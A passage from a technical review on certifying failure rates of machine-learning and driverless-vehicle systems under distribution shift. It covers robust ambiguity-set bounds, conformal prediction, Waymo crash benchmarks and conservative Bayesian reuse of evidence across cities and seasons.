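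Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested prediction sets under a dataset mismatch without reweighting. Six language models learned to sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. When the calibration and test traffic came from the same dataset, the prediction sets missed the right category 3% to 5% of the time. Li then tested models calibrated on one of two datasets, using 2,000 records from the other, in both directions. In all 12 combinations, no prediction set contained the right category.

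Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA-3 8B still chose the right category as their top answer 77.9% and 77.3% of the time in one direction, but only 0.6% and 24.8% of the time in the other. The other four models scored between 4% and 30% in both directions. Accuracy was therefore very low in ten of the 12 combinations of model and direction, although Li concludes that the shift destroyed calibrated confidence rather than accuracy.

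Accurate models could have zero coverage because the thresholds were so high. LLaMA had assigned such high probabilities to its answers on the original data that an answer needed a probability of at least 98.6% to enter the prediction set. On the new data, the right answer never reached that level, even when it was the model's first choice. Between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty, which an operator could notice without knowing the right answers.

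Every correct answer in the new data scored worse than the threshold, but at most a tenth of the calibration records did, so a weighted threshold would have depended almost entirely on those few records. Li recommends recalibrating on data from the new environment or using a method that adapts to drift. Recalibration restores the guarantee for that environment, but it requires labelling new examples from deployment, which reweighting is meant to avoid.

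## What can be guaranteed for every distribution close to the tested one?

Reweighting requires a known deployment distribution. An assessor who doesn't know it can instead decide how far it might be from the test distribution, then bound the failure rate for every distribution within that limit. This is distributionally robust certification. The distributions it covers form an ambiguity set, which usually contains every Q whose distance from P is at most some radius ρ. The certificate is an upper bound on

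max R_Q over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

where D is the chosen measure of distance. The model stays fixed throughout. Developers also use this maximum in training, where they adjust the model to make it as small as possible. Such training may produce a better model, but someone still has to bound the worst failure rate of the finished one. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, pointed out that researchers had given this second task much less attention.

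### Four simple bounds

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of inputs from the test distribution P, so its failure rate R_P is 0.001. The most damaging shift to a new distribution Q makes all the failing inputs more common by one factor and all the others less common by another. The distance between P and Q then depends only on R_P and the new failure rate R_Q, so the assessor can solve for the largest R_Q that the radius allows.

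- **Density ratio.** If no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, R_Q ≤ c R_P. This is the class-ratio bound from the reactor example, applied to single inputs.
- **Chi-squared divergence**, Σ (Q − P)²/P. For this shift it equals (R_Q − R_P)² / (R_P(1 − R_P)), so R_Q ≤ R_P + √(ρ R_P(1 − R_P)).
- **KL divergence** of deployment from testing, Σ Q ln(Q/P). For this shift it equals R_Q ln(R_Q/R_P) + (1 − R_Q) ln((1 − R_Q)/(1 − R_P)), and a computer can find the R_Q at which it reaches ρ.
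- **Total variation distance.** No group of inputs can gain more than ρ in probability, so R_Q ≤ R_P + ρ.

| Limit on the shift | Worst failure rate if R_P is 0.001 | Failure-free tests needed to show R_Q ≤ 0.001 at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.001 | 4,603 |
| Density ratio at most 2 | 0.002 | about 9,200 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.1 | 0.011 | about 470,000 |
| KL divergence at most 0.05 | 0.023 | about 10²⁶ |
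| Total variation distance at most 0.05 | 0.051 | No number is enough |

A distance that looks small can therefore invalidate a claim about rare failures. A change of five percentage points in the mix of inputs is modest, but it is 50 times the share of inputs on which this system fails. The ratings in the collision-avoidance study have the same weakness. A KL divergence just under 0.05 counted as "excellent", but it allows a failure rate of 0.001 to rise to 0.023. A Cramér's V just under 0.10, also "excellent", allows a rise to about 0.012.

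All four bounds increase with R_P, so the assessor can account for sampling error by replacing R_P with its upper confidence bound. After 4,603 tests without a failure, R_P is at most 0.001 with 99% confidence, and every figure in the middle column then holds with 99% confidence. This confidence applies to all distributions in the set at once, because only the estimate of R_P is subject to chance. The last column gives the number of tests needed to meet the limit.

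### A certificate for any model

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√P − √Q)²)

Their theorem covers any loss with a known maximum and requires only its mean and variance under P. For a failure rate it becomes

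R_Q ≤ R_P + 2(1 − ρ²) √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) √(R_P(1 − R_P)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2R_P)

as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √R_P. The proof treats the square root of each distribution as an arrow of length 1. The Hellinger distance fixes the angle b between the two arrows, with cos b = 1 − ρ². The failure rate fixes another angle a, with sin² a = R_P, between the test arrow and the nearest arrow that puts no weight on failing inputs. In the worst case the angles add up, and the bound is sin²(a + b). Some distribution in the set reaches this value, so the bound can't be improved without a smaller set.

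Within a Hellinger radius of 0.1, a failure rate of 15% could rise to 26%, and a rate of 0.1% could rise to 3.0%. The certificate is therefore much more useful for an ordinary image classifier than for a safety system. Even a system that never fails on the test distribution gets a bound of 2.0%, because a distribution within that radius can include some inputs that the test distribution never produces.

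The method's main strength is that it treats the model as a black box. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and to language models including BERT. They report the first useful certificates of this kind at that scale. They also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and Yelp reviews. The certificates held, but the actual error rates were clearly below the certified bounds.

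Another experiment comes much closer to the worst case. Its classifier learned to rely on colour because the handwritten digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a share s of the digits have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance is √(1 − √(1 − s)). For a classifier with no errors on the original digits, the certificate is exactly s, which is the true error rate if the classifier gets every swapped digit wrong.

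For most real shifts the certificate is far too pessimistic. When only the class frequencies change, the Hellinger distance depends on those frequencies alone. The first cat-and-dog tester measured a failure rate of 6% on a test set with 10% dogs. In Germany the share of dogs is 3/7, which puts the two distributions at a distance of 0.275. At that distance the certificate guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 36%, while the true German rate is 9.3%. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every shift of that size, including one in which the extra photographs are those the classifier gets wrong.

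Weber and colleagues drew the ambiguity set around P rather than the test sample, because a sample consists of separate points and any continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from it. They added corrections for sampling error in the mean and the variance. The printed correction appears to leave out part of the error in the mean, because at radius zero the bound equals the measured rate. For a simple count of failures, an assessor can avoid the problem by using an exact upper confidence bound for R_P in the formula above.

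### Allowing every input to move a little

Suppose a new camera makes every picture slightly brighter than the old one did. No new picture is then identical to an old one, so the total variation and Hellinger distances are both 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) consider such measures unsuitable for this reason and use the Wasserstein distance instead.

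The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of turning one distribution into another, where c(x, x₀) is the cost of moving an input from x₀ to x. Wiesbrock used the same optimal transport problem to link temperature to the time of day. If the cost is the change in brightness and every picture becomes 2% brighter, the distance is at most 0.02.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from a result that replaces a search over all distributions with a separate search around each input. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on input x, and let γ be a price per unit of movement. Define

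φ_γ(x₀) = max over x of [ℓ(x) − γ c(x, x₀)]

This is the most that an adversary could gain by moving x₀, after paying for the move. The worst average loss in the set is then

min over γ ≥ 0 of [γρ + average of φ_γ under P]

Any γ gives a valid bound. By definition, the loss at the new position is at most φ_γ(x₀) plus γ times the cost of the move. The average cost is at most ρ, so the average loss is at most the average of φ_γ plus γρ. The theorem also states that the best γ gives the exact worst case, which is harder to prove.

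### Why Wasserstein bounds need smoothness

For a plain failure count, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failing region. Suppose 5% of inputs are 0.01 away from an input on which the system fails. Moving all of them to those failing inputs shifts the distribution by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so a radius that small allows a failure rate five percentage points above the tested one. The assessor would need to know how far each input is from the nearest failure. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding worst-case disturbances is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component with a sharp corner in its response. No known method solves every large NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

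The method therefore requires a smooth loss, whose slope changes at a limited rate. Smoother components, such as ELUs, make this possible. If γ is large enough, the expression inside φ_γ then has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. A large γ works best for small shifts, so the paper guarantees only small to moderate robustness.

A bound on a smooth loss must also be converted into a bound on the failure rate. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, a classifier that answers wrongly assigns the right answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The failure rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. To certify a failure rate of 0.001, the worst average loss would have to be below 0.0007.

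Sinha and colleagues add a sampling term that grows with the complexity of the family of models, because their theorem also covers models chosen using the same data. They warn that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and their graphs of the certificate omit this term. For a fixed model, an assessor can choose γ in advance and apply Hoeffding's inequality to φ_γ on separate test data. With 10,000 inputs and a loss between 0 and 1, this adds 1.5 percentage points, as in the aviation example.

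In Sinha and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, every training method reached at least 99% accuracy, and the certificate stayed above the worst losses they found on test data. But the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images. For the rest, the program was not guaranteed to find the worst disturbance, so the certificate depends partly on the program having found it anyway. Weber and colleagues later compared this certificate with the Hellinger certificate on a small artificial problem with smooth networks. The certificate from Sinha and colleagues quickly became useless as the shift grew, while the Hellinger certificate remained much tighter.

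### Adding randomness instead

Kumar and colleagues make the failure rate smooth without restricting the model. Before the model sees an input, a program replaces it with a randomly altered copy, such as a picture with slightly different colours. Two similar inputs have nearly the same range of random copies, so the model's average failure rates on them must be similar.

Let ψ(d) be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the random copies of two inputs a distance d apart. If ψ is a concave function (one whose slope never increases), the theorem states that

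R_Q ≤ R_P + ψ(ρ)

for every Q within a Wasserstein distance ρ. The proof pairs each old input with its shifted version. The failure rates in a pair differ by at most ψ(d), and because ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ρ) = erf(ρ/(2√2 σ)), where erf is the standard error function.

Colour shifts multiply a picture's red, green and blue values by 2 raised to three separate powers, then rescale the result. With σ = 0.8, an average shift of 0.08, such as making red about 6% stronger, could raise the failure rate by up to 4.0 percentage points. The average shift would have to be below 0.002 to limit the increase to 0.1 points. The randomised method therefore has the same difficulty with rare failures as the simple bounds.

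For some shifts, the guaranteed accuracy does not fall as the shift grows. If the classifier receives only one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled to full intensity, multiplying the channels has no effect. Kumar and colleagues used this method to certify 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size. Randomly rotating all the hues likewise made accuracy independent of the size of a hue shift.

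The certificate allows for sampling error with an exact binomial bound, computed from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. If all the samples came from those images, each image was used about ten times, and the bound understates the uncertainty about new images for the same reason as with the repeated camera frames discussed earlier. The certificate also applies only to the randomised classifier, so the operator must keep adding the random changes in use and accept any loss of accuracy they cause.

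### Letting only named conditions shift

All these sets contain distributions that shift probability specifically toward cases where the model fails. Real shifts usually have causes unrelated to the model, such as a new hospital policy or a wetter climate. Subbaswamy and colleagues make the set smaller by having the user specify what may change.

The user divides the variables into three groups. Immutable variables Z keep their distribution, mutable variables W may change in frequency for any given Z, and all other variables depend on W and Z as they did in the test data. The user also chooses a share s, and the method finds the worst subpopulation that contains that share of the data, is selected only by W and Z, and has the same distribution of Z. No combination of W and Z can become more than 1/s times as common as in the test data, so the method limits the density ratio for these variables.

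Suppose a detector fails on 0.55% of inputs in fog, which make up 10% of the test distribution, and on 0.05% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%. If the density ratio can be as high as 2 on any single input, the failure rate can rise to 0.2%. If only the frequency of fog can change, and it can at most double to 20%, the failure rate can rise only to 0.15%. This tighter bound assumes that the failure rate within fog stays the same.

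To estimate the worst case, the method first trains a separate model to predict the failure rate from W and Z, and then finds the worst share s. It splits the data so that no model predicts a case it was trained on, and corrects the result for prediction errors. The confidence intervals are approximate and hold for large samples. Their width grows roughly in proportion to 1/s, so small subpopulations require much more data. The prediction model can also smooth over a rare group with many failures, which makes the estimated worst case too optimistic.

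Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 10,000 patients held out for the evaluation. They let how often doctors ordered a laboratory test change but fixed the patients' demographics and disease status. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at this hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the data, and the model's accuracy on it was about the same as its accuracy at the second hospital.

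This is rare evidence that such a prediction can match a real shift, but it comes from one pair of hospitals in the same network. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time. The experiment also used the second hospital's ordering rate to help choose the subpopulation, so it shows that the worst case was realistic once the size of the shift was known, but not how to guess that size.

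### Recent extensions

Conformal prediction can also use ambiguity sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization for Uncertainty Quantification* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling error and shift each add a separate correction to the conformal threshold. If no score can move by more than η between calibration and use, adding η to the threshold preserves the guarantee. If a share of the inputs may change arbitrarily, the threshold must instead be set at a higher rank among the calibration scores. With 500 calibration examples and 95% coverage, the threshold is the 476th smallest score without shift and the 486th if 2% of inputs may change arbitrarily. If 5% may change, the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

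Long and colleagues also compare conformal prediction with Wasserstein sets when there is no shift, only sampling error. The certified Wasserstein radius depends on the minimum density of the scores over their range, which is usually unknown. In practice, people therefore tune the radius, so the guarantee no longer holds. The paper recommends conformal prediction as the default when there is no shift.

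*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) applies ambiguity sets to populations of users. In its example, a developer tests an app on people in Hong Kong and wants a guarantee for people in New York. Each user has a personal distribution of inputs, and the shift changes the population of users. An ambiguity set defined by a divergence lets known types of user become more or less common, while one defined by a Wasserstein distance also allows new types.

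Even without a shift, guarantees about users require a lot of data. Suppose 1,000 users each supply 1,000 test results. At 95% confidence, the share of all users who experience a failure rate of at least 10% is at most 7.3 percentage points higher than the share of tested users with a measured rate of at least 3.0%. Najafi and colleagues extend this kind of bound to shifted populations, and note that certification would be impossible without assuming a limit on the shift.

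### Which shifts each set includes

The most surprising gap is that these certificates don't cover any change in how often each right answer occurs. Both Sinha and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues assign an infinite distance to any move that changes the right answer. This sensibly prevents a picture of a cat from becoming a picture of a dog, but it also means that two distributions are infinitely far apart unless they contain the same share of dogs. The first tester's photographs and German ones contain different shares, so no certificate of this kind covers the difference between them.

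| Ambiguity set | Known inputs change in frequency | New kinds of input appear | Every input changes slightly | Right answers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, chi-squared, KL | Yes | No | No | Only if testing included both answers for the same input |
| Total variation, Hellinger | Yes | For a limited share | No | For a limited share |
| Wasserstein with fixed answers | Only among inputs with the same answer | If they resemble old ones | Yes | No |
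| Randomised image transformations | No | No | By the chosen transformation | No |
| Named conditions | For those conditions | No | No | Only if the user lets the answer vary |

A Wasserstein set can include changed outcomes if they have a finite cost. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, assign a cost of 1 to a change between failure and success. The worst failure rate is then R_P + ρ, up to a maximum of 1, exactly as for total variation. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, uses the same bound and explains that a radius of 0.01 guards against a rise of one percentage point. This makes the radius easy to interpret, but the certificate is almost circular, because the assessor has to assume a limit on the increase that the certificate is supposed to bound.

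### Justifying the radius

Test results alone can't show that the deployment distribution lies inside the set, so this needs separate support. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) treats building a small set that contains the true distribution as the main statistical problem, and the certificate as a simple consequence. In its experiments, a version that adapted the set to current conditions did worse overall than a simple benchmark, and it failed sharply when the predictions it relied on were wrong.

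A set drawn around the test sample needs a large radius just to contain the test distribution. *Concave Certificates* (2026) notes that with N samples in d dimensions, this radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes 1,024 times as many samples in 10 dimensions and about 10⁹²⁵ times as many in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. A separate term for sampling error is therefore usually better than a larger radius, because the radius then has to cover only the shift.

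Past shifts are the most natural source for that figure. Suppose a company has measured the distance between test data and actual use at 19 earlier sites. If the next site is exchangeable with them, the chance that its distance exceeds the largest of the 19 is at most 1 in 20. Long and colleagues cite work by Guo that uses conformal prediction to calibrate a radius across earlier problems. But few developers have 19 comparable sites, and a new country or kind of customer may not be exchangeable with the old ones.

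A company with unlabelled data from the new site can measure the distance directly, with the methods described earlier. Sampling error can make the result too small, so the radius should be an upper confidence bound on the distance. Grouping inputs into classes can also make the result too small, because it hides differences within a class. Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance between realistic datasets as largely an open problem.

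Kimura and Tamano multiply the measured distance by 1.5 as a safety margin. They tested this factor in simulations of clinical trials, and an assessor would have to justify it again for another kind of data. The radius strongly affected the result in their real example, which supplemented the control group of a cancer trial with control patients from a second trial. At a radius of zero, their method borrowed the equivalent of 294 patients from the second trial, and the estimated benefit of the treatment fell from 15.6 to 6.5 percentage points. At 0.05 it borrowed 12, and from 0.10 upwards it borrowed none. In the second trial, 36.7% of the control patients had responded to treatment, compared with 12.8% in the first, so the distance between the two groups was about 0.24 or more. The data therefore already contradicted the smaller radii, including zero, where Kimura and Tamano describe the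 result as an optimal balance.

An assessor who can't defend any radius can report the smallest shift that would make the claim false. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this a system's stability. The user specifies an acceptable level of performance instead of a plausible amount of shift, an approach that *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers more intuitive. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, offer a version that covers corrupted inputs and changes in the mix of subpopulations.

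For rare failures, even a small shift can break the claim. If the tested failure rate is 0.001 and the limit is 0.002, a KL divergence of 0.0004 or a total variation distance of 0.001 is enough. Few readers could tell whether such numbers are reassuring. Limiting the shift to named conditions gives a more useful answer. For the detector above, the failure rate would reach 0.2% if fog became three times as common, at 30% of inputs, and anyone who knows the local weather can judge whether that is likely. *The s-value* (2021) similarly measures how sensitive a finding is to shifts in particular variables, so that analysts can collect more data on the ones that matter.

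This approach must still allow for sampling error. Namkoong and colleagues show that stability is harder to estimate for large performance losses, because they depend on rare inputs. As with reweighting, a naive estimate from a test without failures is useless, because it makes the system look stable under any shift. The assessor should start from the upper confidence bound on the failure rate in each condition. If the detector had passed 1,000 tests in fog without a failure, its failure rate in fog could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and that figure should determine how much fog the claim can allow.

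## Can evidence be reused when the operating environment changes?

When a company takes a driverless car to another city, the roads, the weather, the traffic and the habits of other drivers all change. Repeating the tests would be safest, but serious accidents are so rare that collecting the evidence takes years.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the best-known estimate of how many miles a vehicle must drive without a fatality to show that it is no worse than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), restates its main results. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles for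 95% confidence.

Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true rate of fatal events is 20% lower, the RAND figure is 4.97 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatal events and the vehicle about 43, a difference just too large to attribute to chance. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, drove about 100 million miles without a human driver in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months and 4.97 billion would take 25 years.

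Both results assume that every mile carries the same probability of a fatal event. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. But developers keep updating their software, and miles in cities without snow provide no evidence about driving in snow. The bound also depends on the mix of roads. If a type of road made up 1% of the test miles but makes up 10% of the miles in a new city, the class-ratio rule from the reactor example raises the bound to ten times the human rate.

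### Matching human drivers to the same streets

Fleet studies compare vehicles with human drivers on more common outcomes, such as crashes that injure someone. Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles through June. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
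| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The benchmark uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the types of road it uses, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights the human crash rate in each part of a county by its own mileage there. This is the reweighting described earlier, applied to the human drivers instead of the system under test.

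The measured reduction in crashes depends heavily on location. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco crashes with the Phoenix benchmark, the reduction would have been 66% instead of 90%. But the adjustment within counties can't explain the overall result. Even if that adjustment had doubled the benchmark, removing it would still leave an overall reduction of 64%. Waymo also raises the benchmark because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

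The figure also depends on the choice of benchmark and outcome. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* cites the RAVE checklist, which recommends that researchers account for geography, road type and operating conditions in such studies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a smaller reduction of 68% for all crashes serious enough to report to the police.

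Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Results for rare outcomes in a single city can also be weak evidence. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the 1.9 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. A fleet with the same crash rate as those drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

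### The worst case among reasonable beliefs

These comparisons describe streets where the vehicles have already driven. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use conservative Bayesian inference to give the old miles partial credit in a new environment when there are good but uncertain reasons to think that it is no worse. In such cases, they reject both counting the old miles in full and discarding them.

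An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution over possible failure rates. When tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can fully justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few constraints on the prior, which evidence can support. It considers every prior that meets these constraints and reports the lowest confidence any of those priors gives after the tests.

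Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a system's failure rate is at most an ambitious goal ε, and wants to show that it is at most a looser limit r. After n tests without a failure, the guaranteed confidence is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n]

The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, where a system that meets the goal is least likely to pass every test. It puts the rest just above r, where a system that exceeds the limit is most likely to pass them all.

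Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND problem. With 90% prior confidence that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million fatality-free miles are needed to be 95% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as they are. With 10% prior confidence, 476 million are needed. The method is cautious about everything except the prior confidence, and 90% is high for a vehicle that has not yet driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means.

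They then move the vehicle from City A, where it has driven those 69 million miles, to City B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, the vehicle needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in B, and at 80% it needs more than 170 million. This is more than City A needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the vehicle met the safety goal in A but no such belief about B.

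### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a vehicle that stays in one city while the season changes. They treat each season's target operational domain (TOD) as a distribution over driving scenarios, which is an operational profile in the sense used here. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter distribution and 9% of the summer one. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim is that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

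After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. In this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each is worth about an eighth of a summer scenario. Beyond a certain point, more winter evidence stops helping.

The worst prior shows why. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, derived it for this combination of beliefs. With the numbers above, it contains four possibilities:

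| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

Successful winter driving makes it less likely that the vehicle is bad in both seasons. But it can't make it less likely that the vehicle is perfect in winter and bad in summer, because such a vehicle would pass every winter test. Once that is the main remaining doubt, only testing in summer scenarios can reduce it.

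Too much failure-free winter evidence can even reduce confidence in the vehicle's summer performance. A vehicle that fails once in 10,000 winter scenarios will probably have failed by the time it has driven 20,000, so a record of 20,000 without a failure makes it more likely that the vehicle never fails in winter. In this prior, the vehicle that never fails in winter is the one with the bad summer rate. The next table shows how 200 failure-free summer scenarios update the same prior.

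| Failure-free winter scenarios | Confidence in the summer claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.7% |
| 2,200 | 85.8% |
| 5,000 | 83.5% |
| 20,000 | 53.1% |

The first winter success lowers confidence because it rules out a vehicle that always fails in winter, a case the prior had paired with good summer performance.

The prior meets every constraint that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state, yet gives 84.7% where they report 89.9%, so their figure can't be the guaranteed minimum. The exchange rate holds up better, since on this calculation 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 160 summer ones. Winter evidence still reduces the summer testing needed only modestly. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,730 failure-free summer scenarios without it, and about 1,470 with the most helpful amount.

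The result also depends on how the two kinds of confidence compare. Salako and colleagues' formulas imply that if the assessor were at most 80% confident that summer is no worse than winter, no amount of winter driving would raise the guaranteed confidence. The worst prior could then assign all 20% of the doubt about summer to vehicles that are perfect in winter.

### Building confidence in stages

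A company starting a service may care less about the failure rate than about getting through the next year without an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, show how a small deployment can justify a larger one. Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all, and k the amount of future operation divided by the amount already completed without a mishap. The guaranteed probability of no mishap in that future operation is the minimum, over u between 0 and 1, of

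[P + (1 − P)u^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)u]

Here u is the probability that a faulty system would have survived so far. A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a slightly faulty one poses little future risk, so the worst case lies in between. With P at 92% and k at 5, the minimum is about 95%, when u is about 0.7. If a fixed fleet has operated for two months without a mishap, there is therefore 95% confidence that it will get through the next ten months without one. With P at 50%, the same confidence covers only a period one-fifth as long as the fleet's past operation.

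A growing fleet uses up this allowance sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the period covered falls from 5 times the past period to √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times. For a past period of five years, that is 7.2 more years, or 5.8 if production doubles at the end of those five years.

The calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues consider this realistic for heavy trucks in a mine but not for cars sold to the public, which are upgraded often. The assumption also fails when a company expands to a new city, unless it can separately argue that the city is no worse. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained. Bishop and colleagues defend this for early operation, when an accident would be a strong warning, but acknowledge that the method becomes inadequate once a fleet is large enough to have accidents even if it is acceptably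 safe.

### When cautious calculations are not cautious enough

All the calculations above treat tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model adds a parameter λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals the failure rate. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of them.

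Salako and Zhao gave three hypothetical assessors a 5% doubt of this kind. As failure-free tests accumulated, guaranteed confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero, while confidence from the usual calculation approached certainty. A simpler invented example shows why. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a system fails once in 100,000 independent tests on average, and a 5% chance that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing but all its tests give the same result. The probability that the system is the better kind is 87% after 100,000 successes but only 11% after 500,000, because the better kind should have failed by then. An assessor with a record this long should check whether the tests were too similar or failures went undetected.

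Missing detail in the records can also undermine a cautious claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned movement. The monitor can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should, but a coarse log may record either error only as "failure". The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures.

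After one failure, the log's level of detail can determine whether the assessor can regain 95% confidence in the claim. With a coarse log, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, a finite number of further successes is enough. If the log shows which kind of failure occurred, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the overall failure rate, no number of successes is enough. This is because, under the worst prior, every monitor good enough to meet the claim makes only the other kind of mistake, so the observed failure rules them all out. Setting a tiny minimum for each kind of failure makes recovery possible, but it can take about a thousand times as many successes as with the coarse log.

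Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore guaranteed to be conservative only for the evidence and statistical model used. An assessor whose log doesn't distinguish failure types can stay cautious by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest confidence. Salako and Muhammad cite similar findings by Popov, who showed that ignoring a vehicle's different operating modes can make a supposedly conservative result too optimistic.

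### Does "no worse than" assume the answer?

In the seasonal example, the assessor wants to know how safe the vehicle is in summer, but starts with 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. A sceptic could fairly say that this is the point in dispute. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base the 90% on the drop in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, but they do not derive the 90% from it.

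The drop supports the belief only if we assume that this vehicle fails at least as often in the scenarios people call adverse as in the others. Let a be its failure rate in adverse scenarios and b its rate in the others, and suppose that neither changes with the season. The winter failure rate is then 0.14a + 0.86b and the summer rate is 0.09a + 0.91b, so summer is no worse exactly when a is at least b. The 90% is therefore confidence in that assumption, which a measure of the difference between the two seasons can't establish, however precise it is.

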